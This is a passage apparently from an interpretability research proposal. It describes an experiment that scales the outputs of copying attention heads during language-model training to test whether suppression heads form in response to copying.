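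The two kinds of head might give different results. Copying heads might copy all of the withheld words while suppression heads suppress only some of them. In that case, we couldn't infer how suppression develops from the existence of a general copying rule.

### A second arm: weakening copying

The first arm tests how far a rule extends, but it wouldn't explain why suppression forms. For that, researchers would have to intervene on copying during training, as Dahiya and Blondin suggest. It is difficult to weaken copying without rewarding suppression directly. Penalising the model for repeating tokens would reward suppression, since a suppressing head is one way to avoid the penalty. Masking repeated tokens has the same drawback.

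Researchers could scale the outputs of copying heads during training without changing the text or the loss function. Every 100 steps, they would use random strings to find the heads in the first two-thirds of the network that copy most strongly. They would multiply those heads' outputs by 0, 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on the run, until the next check. Repeated checks are necessary because new copying heads kept forming when Şahin and colleagues reset the old ones. In comparison runs, researchers would apply the same scaling to an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, to account for general damage to the model.

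The model may compensate for the scaling, so the scaling factor doesn't reliably measure how much copying took place. Researchers should measure how strongly the residual stream promotes repeated tokens just before the later layers, and relate suppression to that measurement. They should also look for suppressing heads in the weights or with an added prediction, as in the first arm.

If suppression is a response to copying, it should form late or not at all when copying is weak, and early when copying is doubled. If the training text alone sets the order, the timing of suppression should hardly change. Weakening copying will probably slow the model's learning in general, so runs should be compared at the same loss on ordinary text as well as at the same training step. If suppression formed at the usual time with almost no copying, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it develops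 to correct copying, at least at this scale. The heads might still correct other kinds of overconfidence.
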